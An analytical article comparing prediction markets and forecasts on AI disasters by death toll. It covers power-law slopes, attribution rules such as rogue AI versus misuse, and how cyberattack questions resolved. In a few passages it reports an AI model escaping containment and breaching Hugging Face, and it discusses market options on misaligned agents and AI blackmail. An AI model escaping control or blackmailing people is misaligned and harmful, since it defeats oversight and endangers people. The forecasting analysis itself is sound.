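ScroogeMcDuck explained the project in a forum post, *The curve of AI death*. Manifold already had many markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity, but ScroogeMcDuck thought they worked more like opinion polls, since nobody can collect on a correct bet that everyone will die. Markets on smaller disasters mostly avoid this problem.

ScroogeMcDuck's starting assumption was that AI deaths would follow a power law, as deaths in plagues and wars and losses in financial crises seem to. Under a power law, disasters become rarer by the same factor every time the death toll rises tenfold. If that factor were three, and 90 disasters a century killed at least 100 people, then 30 would kill at least 1,000 and 10 would kill at least 10,000. Most disasters are small, but enormous ones are more common than the typical case suggests. *On the frequency and severity of interstate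 wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives the example of a country where heights follow a power law with the same average as Americans' real heights. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The evidence for plagues is weaker than for wars. Cirillo and Taleb examined pandemics over 2,500 years in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) and found that the largest account for so much of the total death toll that the average has no stable value. Corral reanalysed the data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) and agreed that a power law could fit, but found that other curves that make gigantic pandemics much rarer could fit equally well.

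Some people don't expect AI deaths to follow that curve. In ScroogeMcDuck's summary of their view, a few people die in self-driving cars, others lose money to hackers, and a few years later AI kills all eight billion people at once. ScroogeMcDuck thought the arguments for this were too weak to outweigh the pattern of other disasters, but accepted that AI's curve could be "spikier" than usual because events might move faster.

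One argument for a jump is that people would fight back. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects "either relatively few deaths or outright extinction", because people who saw an AI destroying their world would resist desperately. If they either stop it early or lose completely, few scenarios end with a billion dead and everyone else alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect a jump. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" and that an early disaster would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI.

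The disagreement is therefore about whether small and large AI disasters have the same causes. If they do, the frequency of small ones helps predict the frequency of large ones. But if only a superintelligence could kill billions, a long record of crashes and software failures would provide very little evidence about that risk.

A sudden jump could still produce something like a power law. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a simple model in which some property of an AI system, such as the computing power behind it, varies at random. The system does no harm until that property passes a critical value, at which point it jumps to a dangerous state, and the harm increases with the distance past that value. The amount of harm can then follow a power law, but only if the property sometimes goes very far past the critical value. Perrier therefore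 assumed part of what the model is meant to explain, and did not test the model on data.

### What counts as an AI disaster

All eight markets use the same criteria, which Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* sets out in detail. An AI must be the main cause of the deaths, and they must all come from the same source, such as a glitch or an AI attack. The deaths can accumulate over several months, so the 120 sepsis deaths in the invented hospital case would count as one disaster. Injuries and financial damage do not count.

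The AI must also have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. A disaster does not count if the AI was correctly following orders from someone with the authority to give them. So if a general ordered a fleet of armed drones to attack, the deaths would probably not count, however many there were, but they might if a terrorist gave the order. A market resolves Yes once there is a consensus that a qualifying disaster has happened, and otherwise resolves No in January 2040.

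One trader asked whether a pandemic with more than 10 million deaths would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. ScroogeMcDuck had not decided. An obvious blunder by the laboratory's staff or a poor safety record would make a Yes less likely. A Yes would be more likely if the AI's work explained why the pathogen was so infectious and deadly.

These considerations could easily conflict, since an AI might design an exceptionally deadly virus that escapes only because a technician made a mistake. ScroogeMcDuck, who considered artificial plagues a massive risk, called it "shameful" for a market's creator to leave such a large ambiguity. The ambiguity matters most for the markets with the highest death tolls, because few other kinds of accident could kill 10 million people. A trader who gave such a pandemic a 10% chance would not know whether to include any of that 10% in the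 price.

### The slope of the 2040 prices

The prices below, from April 2025, are for disasters before 2040. As with the two Metaculus questions, the difference between each price and the next is the chance that the worst disaster's death toll falls between those two thresholds.

| Deaths | Price for at least this many | Chance that the worst disaster is in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 18% (100 to 1,000) |
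| 1,000 | 60% | 24% (1,000 to 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% (10,000 to 100,000) |
| 100,000 | 29% | 4% (100,000 to 1 million) |
| 1 million | 25% | 7% (1 million to 10 million) |
| 10 million | 18% | 2% (10 million to 100 million) |
| 100 million | 16% | 9% (100 million to 1 billion) |
| 1 billion | 7% | 7% (1 billion or more) |

The price falls about elevenfold, from 78% to 7%, while the death toll rises by seven powers of ten. If the chance of at least N deaths is proportional to N^(−a), the exponent a is

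log₁₀(78 / 7) / 7 ≈ 0.15.

With an exponent of 0.15, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes a disaster about 29% less likely, because 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71. An exponent of 1 would make it 90% less likely, and an exponent of 0 would leave the chance unchanged, as if every AI disaster killed at least a billion people.

The calculation slightly understates the slope. A power law describes how often disasters happen, while a price is the chance of at least one, which cannot exceed 100% however common small disasters are. If disasters happen independently, a 78% chance of at least one before 2040 corresponds to an average of −ln(1 − 0.78), or 1.51 disasters, and a 7% chance corresponds to 0.073. The average therefore falls about 21-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.19.

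Either way, nearly all the expected deaths come from the largest disasters. Even if the worst disaster killed only the minimum number of people in its range, the prices would imply an average of about 79 million deaths, with about 70 million of them coming from the 7% chance of at least a billion deaths. The 100-death market has by far the highest price, but disasters with fewer than 1,000 deaths add almost nothing to the total.

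The prices do not fall evenly as the death toll rises, and the pattern looks a little like a jump from smaller disasters to far larger ones. The prices imply a 42% chance that the worst disaster kills between 100 and 10,000 people, only a 20% chance across the next four ranges combined, and a 16% chance that it kills at least 100 million. But a complete jump would leave almost no chance of a toll between 100 million and one billion, and the prices give that range 9%. With so few traders, the pattern could also be an accident of who bet on which market.

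### How the slope compares with wars

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the death tolls of the larger ones fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53. That exponent applies to the chance of a death toll close to a given number. The exponent for the chance of *at least* that many deaths is always one lower, so 0.53 is the figure to compare with Manifold's.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb analysed 565 conflicts over a much longer period, the last 2,000 years, and included civilian deaths. Their results correspond to an exponent of about 0.67. They also point out that a pure power law cannot hold for arbitrarily large death tolls, because no war can kill more people than there are in the world.

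*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) reports exponents for earthquakes, storms and other disasters. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars with the attacks and battles within them. The table converts all the exponents to the "at least" form.

| Kind of event | Exponent | A tenfold higher toll multiplies the chance by |
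|---|---|---|
| AI disasters (Manifold's 2040 prices) | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| All disasters combined | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Earthquakes | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Wars between states | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Storms | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Armed conflicts over 2,000 years | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Events within a single war | about 1.5 | 0.03 |

The last row shows how much the exponent depends on what counts as one event. Whole wars have exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, but events within a war have an exponent of about 1.5, so very large death tolls are much rarer among them. ScroogeMcDuck's markets add up all the deaths from one AI problem, so whole wars are the better comparison.

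Manifold's curve is far flatter than any of the others. Clauset's power law for wars holds only above about 7,000 deaths, so a fair comparison starts at 10,000 deaths, which Manifold priced at 36%. If larger AI disasters became rarer at the same rate as larger wars, the chance would be 12% for 100,000 deaths, 4% for a million and about 0.1% for a billion. Manifold's price for a billion was 7%, about 70 times as high.

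Reversing the calculation gives an even less believable result. If the 7% is right and AI disasters follow the war exponent, there should be about 32 AI disasters with at least 10,000 deaths before 2040, or more than two a year. Anyone who trusts the power law would conclude that 7% is much too high, but those who expect a jump would instead conclude that wars are a poor guide to AI.

The reasons wars become so large might help decide between these views. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how yearly battle deaths changed during conflicts between 1946 and 2008. The recorded number stayed the same from one year to the next in 44% of cases. Otherwise it could change greatly, and a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. A few large rises in a row can turn a small conflict into a huge one. A model based on these changes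 reproduced the power law for wars between states. Fighting in civil wars tends to lessen once they become very large, which limits their death tolls.

By analogy, a power law makes more sense for AI disasters that can multiply, such as a pandemic or an attack by AI systems that copy themselves, than for a plane crash. Whether the largest of these disasters would subside, as civil wars do, depends on whether people could still stop them. Levin, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could stop a superintelligence.

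Even for wars, estimates of how likely the largest death tolls are remain mostly guesswork. The largest war in Clauset's data is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, and only 51 wars were large enough to include in the power-law fit. The forum post *How bad could a war get?* concludes that a power law is plausible for battle deaths, but that few researchers have checked whether another curve fits better. Forecasters estimating the chance of a billion AI deaths have to take the curve's slope from events far smaller than that.

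### Prices that contradict each other

In early 2025, markets put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 at 55%, and the chance of one killing at least 10,000 at 56%. These estimates can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

A trader could have made a guaranteed profit from the mistake by buying a Yes share on 1,000 deaths for Ṁ0.55 and a No share on 10,000 deaths for Ṁ0.44. At least one of the two would pay Ṁ1 whatever happened, and both would pay if the worst disaster killed between 1,000 and 10,000 people. But the guaranteed profit was only Ṁ0.01 on Ṁ0.99, and the trader might have had to wait almost four years for it.

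The true error is probably much larger than one percentage point. The two prices imply no chance that the worst disaster kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the most likely range in the 2040 markets. If the probability of that range were even 10%, the prices would need to be 11 points further apart.

There is a bigger contradiction between the two sets. Any disaster before 2029 is also a disaster before 2040, so the later deadline should never have the lower probability. Yet in early 2025 the market probability of 10,000 deaths before 2029 was 56%, while in April the probability of the same toll before 2040 was only 36%. These figures are consistent only if the 2029 probability fell by at least 20 points between the two snapshots.

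Very few people traded in these markets. The market on 100,000 deaths before 2029 had 28 traders in early 2025, and each of the others in that set had fewer than 15. In April, the market on 10 million deaths before 2040 had nine traders and a total volume of Ṁ262, about a quarter of what a new user receives for free. An exponent calculated from these prices is at best a rough summary of what a few people thought.

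No prices from 2026 seem to be available for either set. The nearest substitute is Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a market on at least one million deaths. In February 2026 it gave a 15% chance by 2040, compared with 25% in ScroogeMcDuck's market ten months earlier. The newer market excludes disasters that the AI's operators could reasonably have predicted, so the lower figure doesn't show that traders had become less worried. The newer market was also just as thinly traded, with eight traders and a volume of Ṁ338, and it gave the years from 2076 to 2100 almost three times the probability of 2051 to 2075.

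### Metaculus on the loss of a tenth of humanity

Metaculus's forecasts for disasters near the top of this range come from its Ragnarök series, which defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. At today's population, that would be about 800 million deaths.

The chance of an AI catastrophe has to be calculated from two questions. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) covers catastrophes of every kind, and its community prediction was 33% in early 2025. The other is the question about AI as the cause of a catastrophe, which then stood at 40%. Together they give

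0.33 × 0.40 ≈ 0.13,

or a chance of about 13% that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Forecasters disagreed widely on both questions. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 14% to 52% for a catastrophe of any kind, and from 15% to 75% for AI being the cause if one occurred. Someone at the low end of both ranges would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and someone at the high end of both would put it at 39%. The 13% combines the medians of two partly different groups of forecasters and doesn't represent a shared opinion.

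Forecasters with better records seem to have been less worried. In September 2023, a version of Metaculus's forecast that gave them more weight put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 6%. That was still double its figure from June 2022.

The community prediction for a catastrophe of any kind was 35% in both December 2024 and August 2025, although the middle half of the forecasts widened from 15–50% to 10–60%. The predicted chance that AI would be the cause, if a catastrophe occurred, rose from 35% in October 2024 to its early 2025 level, then fell to 27% in September 2025 and 25% in June 2026. Multiplying this last figure by the 35% from August 2025 gives about a 9% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, the most recent estimate these questions allow.

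Metaculus's forecasters also estimated the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by at least 95%. Their forecast was 65% in October 2024, 50% in early 2025 and 22% in August 2025. A 95% fall is 9.5 times as large as a 10% fall, so these forecasts imply exponents of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.67. In ten months, their curve went from as flat as Manifold's to as steep as Cirillo and Taleb's for wars, although there was no large AI disaster in that time.

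## Markets that differ on what counts as caused by AI

All of ScroogeMcDuck's markets use the same attribution rule. Other Manifold markets on similar death tolls use very different ones, and their prices can be far apart. In early 2025, traders in a market that counts deliberate misuse gave a 32% chance of an AI catastrophe with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. In June 2025, traders in a "rogue AI" market that counts neither misuse nor financial damage gave a 3% chance of a million deaths before 2030.

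### Markets that count misuse

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* uses the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition of loss of life, which covers accidental and deliberate deaths from the "use or misuse" of a technology. The Initiative is a research project that, according to MIT's Sloan business school, maintains a database of more than 1,700 AI risks and a tracker that connects them to over 1,400 incidents. The market's price was 70% in December 2025, with three traders, and 73% in February 2026, with six traders and a volume of Ṁ904.

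A Yes requires an official body or a major news organisation to report that a deployed AI system was a primary cause of at least 1,000 deaths, in one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents". The AI must have directly controlled something, such as a vehicle or a weapon, or given a specific instruction that people followed. People can share the blame, but the deaths do not count if human error was the only cause. Vaguer harms, such as the effect of recommendation algorithms on mental health, count only if an investigation ties a specific number of deaths mainly to one system.

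One trader linked to a New York Times article about AI weapons in Ukraine and thought such weapons would likely kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. That seems plausible but could be hard to document, because armies don't usually announce whether a drone or its operator chose a target. AI weapons could kill more than 1,000 people in a war without any report that meets the criteria. Few single strikes kill 1,000 people, so the trader also has to assume that many smaller ones would form a linked chain.

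The market's creator has ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars add up over time, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The creator did not expect many such deaths, and wrote that no car from the robotaxi company Waymo had killed anyone yet. But a very large fleet could still reach the threshold of 1,000 deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If robotaxis did all the driving with a tenth of the death rate, they would kill about 4,000 people a year, 36,000 fewer than now, and pass the threshold in three months.

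The market on a million deaths or $100 billion in damage is called "Will there be a massive catastrophe caused by AI before 2030?" The harm has to be "directly attributable to AI", but it can come from the AI's own decisions, from criminals who misuse it or from its use in a conflict. The 32% price comes from *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a forum post from early 2025. The post compares this market with ScroogeMcDuck's on 100,000 deaths before 2029, which had a lower price even though it required only a tenth as many deaths. It attributes the difference to the $100 billion market also counting misuse and financial damage.

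Financial damage probably matters more in this market than deaths do. At Eterevsky's rate of $10 million per death, the $100 billion threshold is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and a million deaths to $10 trillion. Most of the 32% therefore likely reflects very expensive disasters that kill far fewer than a million people, or nobody. The criteria also don't explicitly exclude stock-market losses. Technology companies lost $1 trillion, ten times the threshold, after DeepSeek's model became popular, although the post's author assumed that the market's creator had more direct harm in mind.

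The MIT AI Risk Initiative used the same two thresholds in a survey of 272 experts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

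If the 18 risks always occurred together, the figure would be only 10%. The market's 32% lies between these extremes, so the survey neither supports nor contradicts it. The survey's definition of a catastrophe was also somewhat wider, because it included a general category of harm to civilization.

### Carlini's three-day window

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions because many people hold confident opinions about AI that are too vague to refute. For half of them, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. A Manifold user turned one of Carlini's questions into a market with six ranges. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* covers the worst harm that AI systems will cause within any three days by 2027.

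In December 2025, the market gave a 64% chance that the worst case would stay below 100 deaths or $100 million, and 5% to each of the three ranges from 1,000 deaths or $1 billion upward. Three people had traded, with a volume of Ṁ86, and both figures were the same as on Manifold in September. The market priced a disaster with over 100,000 deaths the same as one with between 1,000 and 10,000, probably because nobody had thought hard about the difference.

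Manifold also displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, which is even less informative. The midpoints of the five lower ranges contribute only about 3,000 deaths to that average. The rest comes from the top range, which has no upper limit, so the average depends on the number Manifold's software uses for that range. That number must be almost three million to produce an average of 142,000.

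Carlini's rule requires the AI to be the primary cause, in the sense of "who is legally (or morally) at fault". If an AI designs a bridge that collapses, the deaths count unless an engineer reviewed and approved the design, because the engineer is then at fault. Eterevsky suggested something similar in a comment about the CrowdStrike bug, but Carlini's rule is firmer. It could exclude a large share of accidents for as long as companies require a person to sign off on important decisions, even if that person has no realistic chance of finding the error.

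Carlini's questionnaire also defines an "AI system" as one that works without human input. The Manifold market omits this definition, so its traders may be forecasting a slightly broader question than Carlini's. The phrase "by 2027" also leaves unclear whether 2027 itself counts. In Eterevsky's market, that extra year raised the October 2025 price from 25% to 45%.

### Rogue AI

The markets on rogue AI have the narrowest rule about causes. An AI must kill at least a million people by doing something that its operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted. Deaths from human decisions, such as those made in war, do not count if the AI was only a tool. An incident also does not count if the operators knew about the risk and ignored it.

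Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has one version for deaths before 2040 and another for deaths before 2045. In April 2025, the 2040 version was at 10% with a volume of Ṁ200, and the 2045 version was at 24% with a volume of Ṁ90. Each had three traders.

A third Manifold market, with eight traders, uses the same criteria but divides the probability between periods. In February 2026, its prices put the probability of deaths at 3% before 2030, 15% before 2040 and 22% before 2045, with 22% on "Never". The prices and volume had not changed since June 2025, so the February prices were at least eight months old.

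The exclusion of known risks rules out more incidents as people learn more about AI. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that, a company with a similar model could hardly argue that another escape was unpredictable. A worse escape the following year might therefore not count.

The rogue-AI rule is, however, broader than ScroogeMcDuck's in one respect. It adds up deaths from different AI systems if they happen within 365 days, while ScroogeMcDuck's rule requires the deaths to have the same source.

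### Vague markets and abandoned drafts

A few markets have no usable attribution rule. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had a price of 5% and seven traders in March 2025, but no written criteria. Yudkowsky commented that an AI able to kill that many people would usually kill everyone, and that the most likely exception was a pandemic that someone built with the help of a weaker AI. Yudkowsky asked whether that would "even count", and traders can't price the market sensibly without an answer.

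The Manifold market on whether smaller AI death tolls will come before a billion-death event was at 87% in April 2026. It covers only "attributable agentic" deaths but does not define the term. A commenter asked whether 100 deaths from the errors of AI medical assistants would count, or whether an AI had to do something like blow up an office building.

Two other platforms might have provided forecasts from larger groups. The proposed Metaculus question on a rogue AI that acts autonomously had five thresholds, from 100 deaths to a million, all with a deadline of 2050. It would have produced a curve like ScroogeMcDuck's, but for rogue AI alone. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about millions of deaths was due to be open from 10 June to 10 July 2025, but it was still a draft in the queue that December, with a placeholder of 50% for each answer. One reader had said they would hate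 to be right about millions of people being killed, and had suggested a question about AI regulation instead.

Neither question seems to have opened. A related one, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), opened in August 2024 and attracted 23 forecasters. It is about whether governments would respond adequately, so it doesn't help to estimate how likely the deaths are.

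### Two test events

Two invented cases show how the rules differ. In the first, an army's autonomous drones kill 1,200 enemy soldiers in a month, all of them intended targets. In the second, a company's robotaxis kill people at a fifth of the rate that human drivers do, but over six years their software causes 1,000 deaths in separate crashes. The table shows only whether each market counts deaths of that kind, regardless of its threshold.

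| Market or question | Drones that kill their intended targets | Robotaxis that are safer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Probably yes: weapons count | Yes: the creator ruled on this case |
| $100 billion | Yes: use in conflict counts | Unclear: no known rule on adding up crashes |
| Carlini | Probably no: the commanders are at fault | No: only deaths within three days add up |
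| Rogue AI | No: the criteria exclude war | No: the company could predict some crashes |
| ScroogeMcDuck | No: the drones followed authorised orders | Only if the same flaw caused the crashes |
| Eterevsky | No: the operators intended the strikes | Probably no: separate crashes do not add up |
| Metaculus malfunction questions | No: a human gave the order | Probably no: occasional crashes are not unexpected |

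Several answers would change if the drones had instead killed 1,200 refugees after mistaking them for soldiers. Eterevsky's market on Manifold would count the deaths if human operators would not have made the same mistake. ScroogeMcDuck's rule, also on Manifold, would probably count them too, because the drones would not have followed their orders correctly. On Metaculus, the strike would be a malfunction, although negligence by the army could still exclude it. The answer in the MIT market would stay the same.

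Carlini's time limit makes it almost impossible for robotaxi crashes to qualify, because a fleet would have to kill 1,000 people in three days. At that rate, it would kill about 120,000 people a year, three times the number who now die on US roads.

Autonomous weapons and robotaxis already exist, and both are likely to become more common. The MIT market could therefore resolve Yes without any AI behaving in a new or surprising way. Someone who thinks AI developers will solve the problem of rogue AI could still reasonably buy Yes at 73%.

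### How much the wording explains

The rogue-AI markets give a rough idea of how much prices can differ when the wording is the same. For a million deaths before 2040, the price was 10% in April 2025 in a market for that deadline alone, and 15% in June in a market that divides the probability between periods. For 2045, the prices were 24% and 22%. The years between the two deadlines therefore accounted for 14 percentage points in the separate markets and 7 in the divided one. Different traders can apparently produce a gap of about five percentage points even when the rules are the same.

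The fairest comparison between different rules is also between two markets on a million deaths before 2040. In April 2025, ScroogeMcDuck's market was at 25% and the rogue-AI market was at 10%. If about five points of that 15-point gap are due to the traders, the stricter rule accounts for about ten. This split is only a guess, because it relies on a market with three traders.

A five-point difference between traders is too small to explain the 29-point gap between the two markets on 2030. But the $100 billion market counts both misuse and financial damage, and readers cannot tell from its price how much each adds to the probability.

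The MIT market's 73% is even harder to explain. ScroogeMcDuck's market on 1,000 deaths was at 60% in April 2025, although its deadline is four years later. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave only a 70% chance to an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That threshold is a twentieth as many deaths, and the deadline is 15 years later. Perhaps the MIT market's traders expected incidents involving weapons and robotaxis to count, or perhaps the six people who traded were unusually worried about AI.

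The six Samotsvety estimates of the chance that AI causes a million deaths in a year show how much a forecast could depend on who makes it. They were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and one forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%. If the three least worried members had traded in one market and the three most worried in another, the middle estimates would have been 2% and 35%. That 33-point gap is wider than the one between the rogue-AI and $100 billion markets, even though all six forecasters answered the same question. To isolate the effect of an attribution rule, the same people would have to forecast both versions of a question, and no platform seems to have tried this.

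## Questions with short deadlines and how they ended

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2032 or 2040, but a smaller group of questions had deadlines between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. Most were about cyberattacks, and every one with a known outcome resolved No. Forecasters were nearly certain of No by the last day, but on one question, for much of the previous year, they had thought Yes was about as likely as No.

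### Two Metaculus questions on cyberattacks

The Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred about a $1 billion infrastructure disaster opened in May 2023 with a deadline at the end of 2024. It attracted 84 forecasters, and the final forecast was 0.5%, which Metaculus rounds to 1% in its summary. The question about cyberattacks that use large language models (LLMs) opened in September 2023 with the same deadline. It attracted 132 forecasters, and the final forecast was 0.4%.

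The LLM question had a far lower threshold. According to a copy of it on Manifold, *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, an attack had to cause a death, do $10 million of damage, or stop a hospital, a government facility or a company worth $100 million from carrying on its basic functions. Hackers had already done this kind of damage without AI. Manifold's copy of the infrastructure question mentions a 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in the United States for several days, and one in 2022 that disrupted England's National Health Service for weeks. A similar attack in 2024 would have resolved the LLM question as Yes if credible sources had reported that the hackers relied on an LLM.

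No dated forecast from 2023 seems to be available for either question. However, Metaculus publishes a score for the community prediction over the whole life of a question, and the average forecast can be worked out from it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for this Baseline score as

100 × (log₂ P + 1),

where P is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over every moment the question was open.

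The infrastructure question has a Baseline score of 95.1. A constant forecast of 96.7% for No, or 2^(−0.049), would have earned the same score, so the community's average forecast for Yes was about 3.3%. The community forecast had fallen to 1% by mid-September 2024, so it must have been above 3.3% earlier.

The LLM question scored only 16.2, which by the same calculation implies an average probability of 2^(−0.838), or about 56%, for No and 44% for Yes. Since the forecast ended near zero, it must have been well above 44% at times. For example, if it was close to zero for the last 100 of the question's 460 days, it would have averaged about 52% before that.

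Manifold's traders also took the possibility seriously until quite late, with their copy of the question still at 30% on 20 September 2024. Another Manifold market on the same list, about whether criminals would do $1 million of damage with LLM-assisted phishing emails before 2025, was at 68%. A third, which required over $10 million of damage from attacks where an LLM did most of the technical work, was at 16%. Traders seem to have been fairly sure that criminals were using LLMs, but much less sure that anyone would trace a large loss to the models.

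Metaculus also had a version of the LLM question with a deadline three months earlier, at the end of September 2024. It resolved No, with a community prediction of 35% from 32 forecasters. This version included bots, so some of those forecasters may have been bots.

### Scores early and late

Some related questions also have known outcomes. One on Metaculus was whether, before 2025, people would widely attribute a major attack on a G20 country's voting systems to an AI. It had 75 forecasters, and the average forecast was about 7% and the final one 0.1%. The forecast on dschwarz and will_aldred's question about the theft of more than $10 million of intellectual property in an AI cyberattack fell from 8% in mid-September 2024 to 5% a month later. A copy of the question on Manifold resolved No.

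The most recent question is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor* (2025). It would have resolved Yes if a state-backed group had disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 with substantial help from AI. A two-hour outage or losses of more than $1 million would have been enough. The question's background mentions a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had an AI do 80–90% of the work, but that was espionage, which did not count unless it also disrupted operations. The final forecast from 67 forecasters was 4%, and the question resolved No a few months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. RAND's site has since closed.

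The table gives Brier scores for an earlier forecast and the last one available. "Average" means the constant forecast that would have earned the question's Baseline score.

| Question (all resolved No) | Earlier forecast | Brier score | Last available forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion | 3.3% (average) | 0.0011 | 0.5% | 0.000025 |
| Major cyberattack using LLMs | 44% (average) | 0.19 | 0.4% | 0.000016 |
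| Attack on voting systems | 7% (average) | 0.005 | 0.1% | 0.000001 |
| Theft of intellectual property | 8% (September 2024) | 0.0064 | 5% (October 2024) | 0.0025 |
| State-backed attack on infrastructure | no figure available | – | 4% | 0.0016 |

On the LLM question, the average forecast scored only slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. The last-day forecast scored about 12,000 times better, but the forecasters deserve little credit for that improvement, because by then they only had to notice that the year was nearly over and nothing had happened.

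Forecasts drift towards zero when a deadline approaches and nothing happens, as with the 2025 option in Eterevsky's market. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that many of the previous year's Metaculus forecasts looked like a straight line from the starting probability down to zero. The theft question fits this pattern. If the risk was the same every day, an 8% chance in mid-September should have fallen to about 6% by mid-October, close to the actual forecast of 5%.

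Two other forecasts are harder to use because their outcomes are unclear. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a 0.5% chance of a major attack with self-replicating LLMs before 2025, but its page for the question did not yet show an outcome. A Metaculus community named after the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether generative AI would be an important cause of a large-scale cyberattack in 2025. The forecast was 19%, based on three forecasters, and the outcome does not seem to be available.

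### ProjectVictory's list of incidents for 2025

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* had much higher prices, partly because one death was enough for most of its deadly options. Its creator, ProjectVictory, let traders suggest incidents and gave each one its own probability. The market had 20 traders on 18 April 2025 and 27 in May. These are the options that required a death or could involve one:

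| Option | 18 April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly accident with a self-driving vehicle, driver present | 83% | 77% |
| Another deadly crime planned with an LLM | 66% | 66% |
| Deadly incident with autonomous military equipment | 62% | 56% |
| Deadly accident with a self-driving vehicle, no driver present | 60% | 54% |
| Serious incident directly due to a misaligned agent | 38% | 47% |
| Serious incident with persuasion or blackmail by an AI | 37% | 38% |
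| Deadly incident with autonomous manufacturing equipment | 41% | 36% |
| Deadly incident due to an AI medical system | 43% | 33% |

An incident had to involve a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage to count as "serious". A misaligned agent is an AI that pursues goals its users and developers did not intend.

If the May prices were well calibrated, about four of these eight options should have resolved Yes. The market would have been a useful test of calibration because its prices were not close to zero or 100%, but the outcomes do not seem to be available.

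Real events from 2025 would not have settled all of the options. In April, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT about his mental health, and his parents sued OpenAI, according to the economics site EconoFact. ProjectVictory's definition of the persuasion option required the AI to be heavily involved in "the extortion process", which suggests blackmail rather than a harmful conversation. A trader who read only the option's name could have counted Raine's death as persuasion and bought Yes for an event that the definition excludes.

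### The argument over "directly and unambiguously"

ProjectVictory promised to be strict about misaligned agents, requiring unambiguous proof that the AI had acted "maliciously and intentionally". One commenter thought that nothing would ever meet this standard, and that a No would therefore reflect the resolver's judgment more than the behavior of AI.

ProjectVictory replied that the rule was meant to prevent a Yes based on rumours or speculation, and that it was deliberately strict because the market was mostly meant to resolve Yes if something new happened. ProjectVictory believed that, of the incidents on the list, only fatal accidents with self-driving cars had happened in earlier years.

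The commenter answered that causes are never that clear in practice, and that traders needed to know what evidence would be enough. They asked whether ProjectVictory would accept evidence that convinces most people, or require an investigator's sworn statement that the AI was responsible and the incident would not have happened without it. The commenter suggested either rewording the options as "Will I believe that..." or relying on a public database of AI incidents.

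In reply, ProjectVictory set a lower standard for the other options, requiring only official confirmation that AI was directly involved. For example, a car crash would count if the car crashed itself on autopilot, but not if another driver hit it. ProjectVictory did not require proof that the incident would have been impossible without AI, because that would take "unreasonable amounts of speculation". Eterevsky does require this, so an AI-assisted crime could count for ProjectVictory but not for Eterevsky.

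The two of them also discussed a man who had used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel at the start of 2025. ProjectVictory agreed that this could count as an AI safety incident, and added an option for "another" such crime so that the Cybertruck case would not resolve it immediately. They also discussed a warehouse robot that crushed a man in 2023 after its sensors reportedly misidentified him as a box. ProjectVictory thought a similar death would probably count even if someone at the site had made a mistake, although the written rules exclude incidents caused by operator error.

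Another trader bought Ṁ25 of Yes on the military option because of scattered reports from the war in Ukraine. ProjectVictory had not heard of a qualifying case and asked for a link. ProjectVictory added that a weapon that kills its intended target is not an incident.

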